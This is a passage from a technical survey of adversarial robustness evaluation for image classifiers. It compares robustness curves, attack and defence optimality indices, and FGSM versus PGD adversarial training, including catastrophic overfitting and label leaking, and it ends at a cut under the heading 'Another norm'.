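A reader with thirty defences to rank will want one number for each. The area under the curve is an obvious candidate because it uses every budget. An image with distance dᵢ counts as correct at all budgets below dᵢ, so it contributes a strip of height 1/n and width dᵢ to the area. Adding up the strips gives

area = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n,

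which is the mean distance. The distances of Model A add up to 73 and those of Model B to 65, so the areas are 7.3/255 and 6.5/255.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% | A |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 40% | 60% | B |
| Median distance | 5/255 | 9/255 | B |
| Area under the full curve | 7.3/255 | 6.5/255 | A |
| Area up to ε = 10/255 | 5.7/255 | 6.4/255 | B |

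Model A has the larger total area because it is more accurate at large budgets. Model B has 1.0/255 more area between 3/255 and 10/255, but Model A has 1.5/255 more beyond 10/255 and 0.3/255 more below 2/255. If the plot stopped anywhere between 5.5/255 and 13/255, Model B would have the larger area. Model A's lead also depends heavily on the one image with its largest distance. If that distance were 12/255 instead of 20/255, the two areas would be equal.

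A few extreme images hardly affect the median distance, but the median leaves out a lot, including accuracy on unperturbed images. Model B would have the same median if it classified its first three images correctly when unperturbed and misclassified them at a perturbation of 1/255.

The area also mixes two properties, since it equals the clean accuracy multiplied by the mean distance of the correctly classified images. The area is 0.9 × 8.1 for Model A and 0.7 × 9.3 for Model B, so Model B is more robust on the images it gets right. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, warn that areas are not directly comparable between models with different clean accuracy. The warning matters most for comparing attacks, because images that the model already gets wrong should not count as successes for the attack. Someone choosing a defence can reasonably count clean errors, because they make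 the model less useful.

### The argument over a single budget

Public leaderboards mostly avoid these difficulties by fixing ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) give the main arguments for this in *RobustBench*. They chose budgets from the literature that should leave an image's true label unchanged. Each leaderboard has a clearly defined threat model, which matches the one its models were trained against. They criticise an earlier benchmark for testing models outside their intended threat models and with excessively large perturbations. A fixed budget also lets them run the same standard attack on every submission, independently of the model's designers, and by 2021 they had more than 120 comparable evaluations. Repeating the attack at ten budgets would take several times as much computation.

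These are good reasons for testing a stated claim at its stated budget, but weaker reasons for ranking training methods at that budget alone. If no change of up to 8/255 alters the true label, no change of up to 4/255 does either, so the argument about labels sets an upper limit on ε without singling out a value below it. It would equally support a curve from 0 to 8/255. Nobody has shown that attackers favour 8/255 over 6/255. A fixed target also gives designers an incentive to push distances just past it, which would raise the leaderboard score but do little for robustness at larger budgets.

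The computation needed to draw whole curves is now a weaker argument against using them. Liu and colleagues drew curves for 55 ImageNet models by searching for the smallest perturbation budget at which an attack succeeds on each image. More recent work has tried to make whole curves a routine alternative to testing at a fixed budget, starting with a measure of how close an attack comes to the best available curve.

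### Scoring an attack against a frontier

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward or backward passes through the network per image. For each image, they kept the shortest distance at which any attack had succeeded. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest curve the attacks can produce together.

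Their optimality score, which later work calls the Attack Optimality Index, compares the area under an attack's curve with the area under the frontier:

index = (R(0) · ε₀ − area of the attack) / (R(0) · ε₀ − area of the frontier).

ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas are measured up to that budget. The product R(0) · ε₀ is the area of a rectangle whose height is the clean accuracy and whose width is ε₀. If an attack never succeeds within ε₀, the area under its curve equals that of the rectangle and it scores 0, while an attack that finds the shortest known distance for every image scores 1.

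Suppose the distances of Model A form the frontier. The box has an area of 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the frontier an area of 7.3. An attack that finds a distance of 10 instead of 7 for the sixth image has an area of 7.6, so its index is 10.4/10.7, or 97.2%. However, it overstates the accuracy at ε = 8/255 by ten points. If the most robust image had a distance of 40 instead of 20, the same mistake would give an index of 98.9%, because the box would be larger. An attack can therefore score close to 100% despite sizeable errors at particular budgets, and a difference of one point between two attacks may be important.

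On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, the targeted version of Auto-PGD had the highest average index, 97.6%. FGSM reached 62.9% and one implementation of DeepFool only 46.8%. No attack reached 100%, so combining several would tighten the curve. Scores also depended on the implementation. For the ℓ1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its designers' code but about 26% in another library, which by default restarted the attack five times and used up its queries before trying smaller perturbation budgets.

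### Attack ensembles for whole curves

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, adapted this method of scoring attacks to evaluate defences. They collected 20 published CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, and measured curves for each on 1,000 images under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its budget during the run. Most attacks can restart from random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

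Running the whole pool on every image gives the attack frontier but takes too much computation for routine use. For each norm, a greedy procedure selects an ensemble that needs fewer queries. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the extension that raises the average index most per extra query, until it reaches a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later. Scionis's group chose the ensembles on 17 defences and tested them on the other 13. The average index on the two sets of defences differed by less than 0.4 points.

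The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out defences, using 12,000 queries. The reference perturbation budget is the standard one for each norm and dataset, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Norm | Average index of AutoAttack | Average index of the ensemble | Defences where the ensemble's index was at least as high | Defences where its accuracy at the reference budget was at least as low | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
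|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensemble's advantage is clearest for ℓ2, where its largest gain was on an ImageNet model that kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but 15.5% under the ensemble. For ℓ∞, the norm that most papers use, AutoAttack was slightly better at the reference budget.

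Comparing whole curves favours the ensemble in two ways. First, the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensemble, and AutoAttack is not in that pool. Second, AutoAttack produces no distances, so Scionis's group ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below these lines, they overstate accuracy and make AutoAttack look weaker. The gap for ℓ∞ is only 0.4 points, so this error could affect the result. The comparison at the reference budget has neither problem.

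AutoAttack stops attacking an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so the number of queries varies. On the held-out defences, it used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image to measure a single point at the ℓ∞ reference budget. The ensemble uses 12,000 queries but measures the entire curve, so the extra computation is modest for the information it adds.

### Rankings that change with the budget

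Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

Some of the reversals are large. At the ℓ2 reference budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a model by Wang and colleagues, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, was 70.3% accurate. A model by Maini and colleagues, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, was 58.9% accurate. The curves cross at a larger budget, and the Maini model has slightly more total area under its curve.

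For ℓ∞, however, Scionis's group report only one pair of defences whose curves cross beyond the reference budget. A single crossing swaps two models, so it cannot change the ranks of all ten. The two findings are compatible because the rankings also cover budgets below the reference. Nine of the ten budgets are percentiles of the measured distances. If a model keeps 54% accuracy at 4/255, the other 46% of its images have distances of at most 4/255, so almost half of an evenly spaced set of percentiles would fall at or below that budget. Close to ε = 0, the ranking nearly matches the order by clean accuracy, which can be very different from the order under attack. Chance also contributes, because the three best ImageNet models had accuracies of 54.1%, 54.0% and 53.1% at the reference budget, and a handful of the 1,000 images could reorder them.

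The published accuracies and areas nevertheless imply more than one ℓ∞ crossing. If one model is more accurate than another at the reference budget but has less area under its curve, the other must be more accurate at some other budget. This is true of four pairs of ImageNet models. For instance, a model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came first at the reference budget, with 54.1% accuracy, but only fourth by area. On CIFAR-10, a model by Cui and colleagues led one by Gowal and colleagues by 67.9% to 66.7% at 8/255 but had less area. These figures do not show where the curves cross. The report of a single crossing beyond the reference budget can be right only if all the other crossings lie below that budget.

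### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing a reference budget, Scionis and colleagues define a second frontier. For each image x, it takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves:

d*(x) = the maximum of d(x; f) over all models f.

These distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index of a model is then

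DOI(f) = area under the curve of f / area under the defence frontier.

The integration continues until the defence frontier reaches zero, so both areas are complete. A complete area is a mean distance, so the index is the model's mean distance divided by the mean of the largest distances. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞, the model by Gowal's group came first with 87.7% and the one by Cui's group second with 83.8%.

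The denominator is the same for every model, so the scores rank models by mean distance. The pool of models affects only the scores, not the ranking. Suppose Models A and B are the whole pool and find the same images easy and the same images hard. The largest distances then average 8.3/255, and the scores are 88% and 78%. If the images that are hardest for A are the easiest for B, the average rises to 11.4/255 and the scores fall to 64% and 57%, although neither model's mean distance has changed. Adding a third model could lower both scores further but could not reverse their order. Scionis's group have released a fixed reference pool to keep scores comparable over time.

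The ranking of defences depends on the norm. The model by Gowal's group, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, came first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks came first under ℓ1, third under ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th under ℓ∞. Choosing an overall winner therefore requires deciding how much each norm should count.

Comparing curves also requires deciding how much each budget should count. The index weights every budget equally up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero, whereas accuracy at 8/255 counts only that budget. In the index, one more point of accuracy over a range of 1/255 counts as much at 30/255 as at 3/255, though an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may never use the larger budget. Model A scores higher than Model B with equal weights up to 20/255, but lower with equal weights up to 10/255. Scionis and colleagues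 acknowledge that an area does not show where along the curve a defence is strong, and they advise users to consider which part matters to them. For a user with a maximum budget in mind, the area up to that budget is a better summary than the full area.

A mean distance is also very sensitive to failed attacks. Suppose a model has a mean distance of 10/255, and the attacks return 128/255 instead of 10/255 for 1% of the images. Accuracy at any one budget changes by at most one point, but the mean distance rises by 12%, more than twice the relative gap between the two leading CIFAR-10 models. The pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, whereas AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Scionis's group state that the pool does not reliably evaluate defences that mask their gradients. Such a defence could therefore get a very high index, so a tester should rule out masking before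 calculating one.

The same caution applies to a shortcut they propose for developers. A developer attacks a new defence with the 4,000-query ensemble and compares the result with the 12,000-query curve of an established defence. If the new curve is lower everywhere, the developer can reject the new defence, because more queries could only lower its curve further. This proves that the new defence falls short of the established one's measured curve. But the established defence's true curve may be lower than its measured one, and if that defence masks its gradients, the developer could reject the more robust of the two.

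## Adversarial training on single-step attacks

Defences such as thermometer encoding mask their gradients through an unusual component. An ordinary network can also learn to mask its gradients, especially if it trains on single-step attacks. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples generated against the network's current weights as training images. With FGSM, this takes one extra gradient per batch, which roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training, whereas PGD takes one extra gradient per step. FGSM was the first practical choice because it needs less computation, but the accuracy-versus-perturbation curves of the resulting networks are among the easiest to misread.

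### Half clean loss, half FGSM loss

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network to minimise

½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y).

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the loss on the FGSM version of the same image, which the training program recomputes as the model's weights change. The experiments used only a weighting of one half.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation, so the loss in the second term is the true worst-case loss. For an image of the first class with score s, this loss equals ln(1 + e^−(s − ε‖w‖₁)), which is small when s is well above ε‖w‖₁. For a deep network, the second term uses the loss at only one permitted point, and another permitted point may have a higher loss.

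On MNIST at ε = 0.25, training with this objective reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the images it still misclassified was high, at 81.4%. Error on clean images also fell, from 1.14% for the same large network without adversarial training to an average of 0.78% over five runs. Training on random noise instead left the FGSM error at 86.2% with noise of exactly ±ε and at 90.4% with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

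Goodfellow's group also tested each network on adversarial images computed on the other. Images from the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, and images from the trained network caused an error rate of 40.9% on the original. The 19.6% is higher than the 17.9% from the white-box attack. With 10,000 test digits, a gap of 1.7 points is unlikely to be chance, so FGSM had probably become slightly worse at finding adversarial images for the network trained against it.

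### One-step and multi-step curves on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to Inception v3 on ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions, made with a single step towards the least likely class, and gave those images a weight of 0.3 in the loss. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16/255 for every image, because networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only at that value. The table shows accuracy under the one-step attack and under its multi-step version.

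| ε | Trained network, one step | Trained network, many steps | Undefended network, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 78.3% |
| 2/255 | 73.5% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| 4/255 | 74.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 8/255 | 74.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 16/255 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

(The trained network has two clean accuracies because the multi-step test used weights from slightly earlier in training.)

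The gain against the one-step attack is very large, since the undefended network was only 29.5% accurate at 16/255. But the curve is almost flat and even rises between 2/255 and 8/255, and true robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows. The multi-step attack removes nearly all of the gain. At 2/255, Kurakin's rule gives only two or three steps, yet these reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 29.1%. Some real robustness remains at that budget, perhaps 6 points more than without the defence, but by 8/255 the advantage is about 1 point.

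### Label leaking

When Kurakin's group trained and tested with ordinary FGSM instead, the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 86.2% of FGSM images at ε = 2/255 and 88.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, therefore, at least 12% of the images were misclassified when clean but classified correctly after the attack.

They attribute this to FGSM's use of the true class to compute the perturbation. A single step is a simple, predictable transformation, so the perturbations computed for "terrier" may share a pattern that differs from the pattern for "fire engine". A network that trains on many such images can learn to identify the class from the perturbation. The test images contain the same clue, because the tester also gives the attack the true class. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. It disappeared with one-step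 attacks that do not need the true class, such as the step towards the least likely class, and with multi-step attacks, whose perturbations are less predictable. They advise testers who want a one-step attack to use the predicted class instead of the true one.

A curve that counts clean errors at every budget hides this symptom, because it can never rise above the clean 76.6%.

The clue about the class may not fully explain label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels. In its measurements, input gradients have a slightly negative correlation over a range of small budgets, so a step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss. A curved loss alone could then make the perturbed image easier to classify.

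### How training can weaken its own attack

Ideally, adversarial training would minimise the highest loss within the perturbation budget, but single-step training minimises the loss at the point reached by one gradient step. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a flexible network can make this loss small in two ways. It can become robust, so that no permitted perturbation has a high loss, or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that the gradient step leads to a point with low loss even if other permitted perturbations have a high loss. They call the second outcome a degenerate minimum, and the training loss alone does not distinguish it from robustness.

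They examined Kurakin's trained Inception v3 for signs of this. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of a multi-step attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat. One-step images computed on the trained network were also less effective against another, undefended network, Inception v4. They lowered its accuracy to 68.9%, compared with 60.8% for images computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

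Two simple attacks confirmed the weakness at ε = 16/256. The trained network kept 73.4% accuracy under the white-box one-step attack but only 63.7% under a black-box attack using images made on Inception v4. Tramèr's group then moved every value by ε/2 in a random direction before taking a gradient step of ε/2. This needs no more gradient computations than FGSM but lowered accuracy to 35.2%. Two gradient steps lowered it only to 41.7%, so for this network a random first step helped the attacker more than a gradient step did.

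Ensemble adversarial training is meant to prevent the problem by taking some of the training perturbations from other networks. The program picks a source at random for each batch, either the current network or one of several fixed, previously trained ones. Changing the current network's weights cannot weaken perturbations from a fixed network. To evaluate each training method, Tramèr and colleagues transferred a range of attacks from networks that were not used in training and recorded the worst result.

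| Training of Inception v3 | Clean accuracy | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Single-step adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

The ensemble method does 3.4 points worse against the white-box one-step attack but 6.8 points better against transferred attacks. A larger network trained this way placed first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition, in which attackers did not have its weights. White-box multi-step attacks still caused about as many errors with the ensemble method as with training on one-step attacks alone. The results therefore support only a claim about transferred attacks, which is all that Tramèr's group claimed.

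### Fast adversarial training and the sudden collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived single-step training with a small change. Their attack starts from a random perturbation between −ε and ε, takes one FGSM step of size α, and clips the resulting perturbation to the same range. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them against 50-step PGD with 10 restarts.

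| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, α = 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, α = 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
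| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The FGSM runs took about 12 minutes and the PGD run took 69, all with the same techniques for fast training. Wong's group describe their method as just as effective as PGD training. This is true when the comparison is with the 45.8% published for an older PGD-trained network with a different architecture, but their own PGD run scored 4.6 points higher than their method.

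FGSM training can still produce real robustness. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained small networks at ε = 0.3 and computed their exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 with an optimisation method from formal verification. Robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. On ImageNet, FGSM training reached 43.4% accuracy at ε = 2/255 in 12 hours. An earlier fast method, "free" adversarial training, took 52 hours to reach about the same accuracy.

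The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong's group named catastrophic overfitting. The network is moderately robust for many epochs (passes through the training data). Within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD then falls to nearly zero, even on the training images, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong's group recommends running a 5-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopping when accuracy under that attack drops suddenly. This preserved some robustness, but the FGSM network stopped early was 14 points less accurate on clean images than the one that overfitted.

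Catastrophic overfitting is not limited to FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows the same collapse in training with one step of DeepFool.

### Gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps because it varies the training examples, whereas plain FGSM changes each pixel value only by ±ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this idea by restricting 10-step PGD to changes of ±ε in every pixel value. Training with this restricted PGD gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so the added variety was unnecessary.

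They argue that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. If r is α/ε and we ignore the limits on pixel values, the root-mean-square change per value is at most

ε · √(1/3 + r²/2 − r³/6).

With Wong's best step, r = 1.25 and the change is about 0.89ε, or 7/255. With α = 16/255, r = 2 and the change is the full ε, which fits the collapse in the table. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start. Both used early stopping. A shorter step helps because the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. However, the random start raised the largest workable training budget on CIFAR-10 only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

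To measure how nearly linear the loss is around an image, Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment as the average of

cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)),

where η is a random perturbation with every value between −ε and ε. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region, alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the epoch of the collapse.

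The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. No such individual filter was found in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty proportional to one minus the alignment. FGSM training with this penalty did not collapse at any tested budget up to 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. This is better evidence that alignment plays a causal role than the simultaneous fall in alignment and accuracy, because it shows what happens when alignment is kept high. However, the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and lost much of the time that single-step training saves. On ImageNet at 6/255, the network trained with a random start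 collapsed after three epochs and the one trained with plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. This difference may be due to chance, since they ran each method only once on ImageNet.

### Explanations and remedies from 2025 and 2026

*SORA* (2026) sorts the many later remedies by their main strategy, such as adding randomness to the attack, penalising unwanted behaviour in the loss, or adapting the step size. Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong inside the network.

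*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, studies training images whose loss falls after the attack, although the attack is supposed to raise it. A few of these "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse, and the proposed remedy penalises them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost none of the features that several classes share, but their disappearance could be a consequence of the collapse as easily as its cause.

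*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a predetermined answer. On this view, the network has learned to treat the FGSM perturbation as a trigger. This resembles label leaking, where the perturbation also reveals the class.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the weights at intervals much shorter than an epoch. Within 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46%. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by about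 three quarters. Gradient descent on that loss therefore does little to move the network back to the robust weights.

Pan's remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. This is not enough for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so he adds loss terms that keep the logits of clean and perturbed images close. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. All figures except Pan's own come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which he built with Xin Yao. Each run keeps the weights with the best validation result, so plain FGSM does not score zero.

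| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| Penalty on abnormal examples | 47.4% | 22.7% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% |

Averaging the weights adds about 6 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, so the last row is the fairer comparison for Pan's method. In that comparison, his single-step training matches multi-step training in about half the time, 1.05 hours instead of 2.

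The evidence that the collapse can now be prevented is weaker. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, but Pan notes that four clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The reset never took effect on CIFAR-100, so the small lead there comes from the extra loss terms, whose strengths he tuned for each dataset. He also reports one run of the underlying method in which robustness on the test images disappeared while validation accuracy under PGD stayed high, a failure that the reset would miss. Other remedies have been unreliable on new data. Training with the penalty on abnormal examples averaged 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points between runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

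### The FGSM and PGD curves of a collapsed network

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM run, two curves for the same network diverged widely. Both start at the clean accuracy at ε = 0, which was about 85% in Wong's similar run. The accuracies at the training budget of 8/255 were as follows.

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
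| PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |

After the collapse, the FGSM curve is as high at 8/255 as at zero. This shows only that, for most images, the network withstands one of the permitted perturbations, the one FGSM produces. The curve may well dip between zero and 8/255. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of collapsed networks tend to have more values between 0 and ±ε than those of robust networks, and Kurakin's networks trained at one ε were robust only at that ε. An FGSM test at several smaller budgets might therefore reveal the collapse, while a test at 8/255 alone would make the network look twice as robust as before.

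The PGD result supports a much stronger conclusion, because an upper bound of 0.0% rules out robustness on these test images at 8/255 or any larger budget. However, PGD needs enough steps to reveal the failure. In Pan's runs, ten steps revealed it, but accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, much as it did under FGSM.

The 40.1% accuracy measured before the collapse is less conclusive. FGSM and PGD gave similar accuracies at that point, as they should when the loss is nearly linear, so severe gradient masking is unlikely. A different kind of attack could still lower the accuracy.

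## Adversarial training on multi-step attacks

A network trained on FGSM images can learn to resist FGSM without becoming robust. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images instead, and the leading models on public leaderboards are still trained in much the same way.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Mądry's group replace each image's loss with the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

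minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where the maximum runs over every permitted δ and the average over the training images. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's. The idea of minimising a worst case is older than neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about it in 1939.

A low value of this objective guarantees robustness within the perturbation budget. If the largest cross-entropy loss for an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, the true class has a probability above one half under every permitted perturbation, so no permitted attack can change the prediction. But nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network. Training instead uses the loss that PGD reaches, which may be smaller than the maximum, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness.

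### The training loop and its cost

Each update of the weights takes five steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and hold the weights fixed.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget and run k steps of PGD from there.
3. Compute the loss on the final perturbed images, using their original labels.
4. Take the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and update them.
5. Discard the perturbed images and go on to the next batch.

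Mądry's group trained only on the perturbed images, whereas Goodfellow's objective gives the clean ones half the weight. They ran PGD once per image in each epoch, since the same image gets a new random start in the next epoch. They used 40 steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3 for MNIST, and 7 steps of size 2/255 at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

An attack with k steps adds k gradient computations to each update, so 7 steps require 8 instead of 1. Training time rises by somewhat less, because the attack does not need the gradients of the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure compute in forward passes through the network. An ordinary update takes about 3 and each attack step about 2, so training takes about 5.7 times as much compute with 7 steps and about 28 times as much with 40. Their own recipe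 has 10 steps and a loss that also uses the clean image. It takes 27 forward passes per update, nine times as many as an ordinary update.

### Why the attack's output can stand in for the maximum

Step 4 treats the perturbed image as a constant, although a change in the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. If a single perturbation δ* gives the largest loss, and the loss is smooth in the weights, then the gradient of the maximum loss is ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y). Suppose perturbation A gives a loss of 2.0 and the next-worst, B, gives 1.5. A small update that lowers A's loss to 1.9 also lowers the maximum to 1.9, unless it raises B's loss above 1.9. But if the attack returns B, the update lowers B's loss and may raise A's, which happens in an extreme form when single-step training collapses.

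The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for real networks. Common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, have a kink where the derivative jumps. Mądry's group reply that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, which seems fair. A more serious problem is that PGD may stop at a local maximum. In that case, the group apply the theorem to a smaller region in which that maximum is the largest, but this shows only that the update lowers the loss at the perturbation PGD found, and the loss may rise elsewhere in the permitted region.

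Their corollary also covers ties, but it is wrong in that case. Suppose A's loss is 2 + w and B's is 2 − w for some weight w, which is now 0. Gradient descent on A's loss lowers w, but at w = −0.1 B's loss is 2.1, so the maximum has risen. In fact, any change to w raises the maximum. Fabian Latorre and colleagues published a counterexample to the corollary in 2023.

The case for PGD training is mostly empirical. The stronger evidence is that the trained network stays robust to attacks that were not used in training. Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was only about two points lower than under Mądry's own 20-step PGD. The steady fall in loss on PGD examples during training is weak evidence, because single-step training also lowers the loss on its own examples.

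### The 2017 results

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a simple network and for one ten times as wide.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
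| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Only PGD training leaves a network with more than negligible accuracy under PGD. Widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 8 percentage points and its accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2. The need for capacity was clearer on MNIST, where the smallest networks learned to classify digits in ordinary training but gave every digit the same label after PGD training. Mądry's group explain that a decision boundary that keeps a whole box around every image on the correct side must be more complicated than one that separates only the images.

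A larger MNIST network did far better, correctly classifying 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% under the hardest attack the researchers tried, at ε = 0.3. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach", published both networks and challenged others to attack them.

#### Other budgets

Mądry and colleagues also plotted accuracy against ε. At values of ε below the one used in training, both the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were at least as accurate as at the training value. This must be true of accuracy under the strongest possible attack, but it was worth checking because one-step training at a fixed ε had produced networks that failed at smaller values. Accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply just beyond ε = 0.3. The researchers mention no similar drop for CIFAR-10.

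The MNIST network's first layer may explain why. Only 3 of its 32 filters are active, and each has a single nonzero weight, so it outputs zero for any pixel darker than some threshold and a scaled copy of the brightness above it. The network learned this operation, which is close to rounding, during training. A black background pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 can stay below the threshold. With a slightly larger budget, the attacker could push the whole background above it at once, which would make accuracy drop sharply, though Mądry's group do not test this explanation. When they built such filters into a network by hand and left out adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

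#### Another norm

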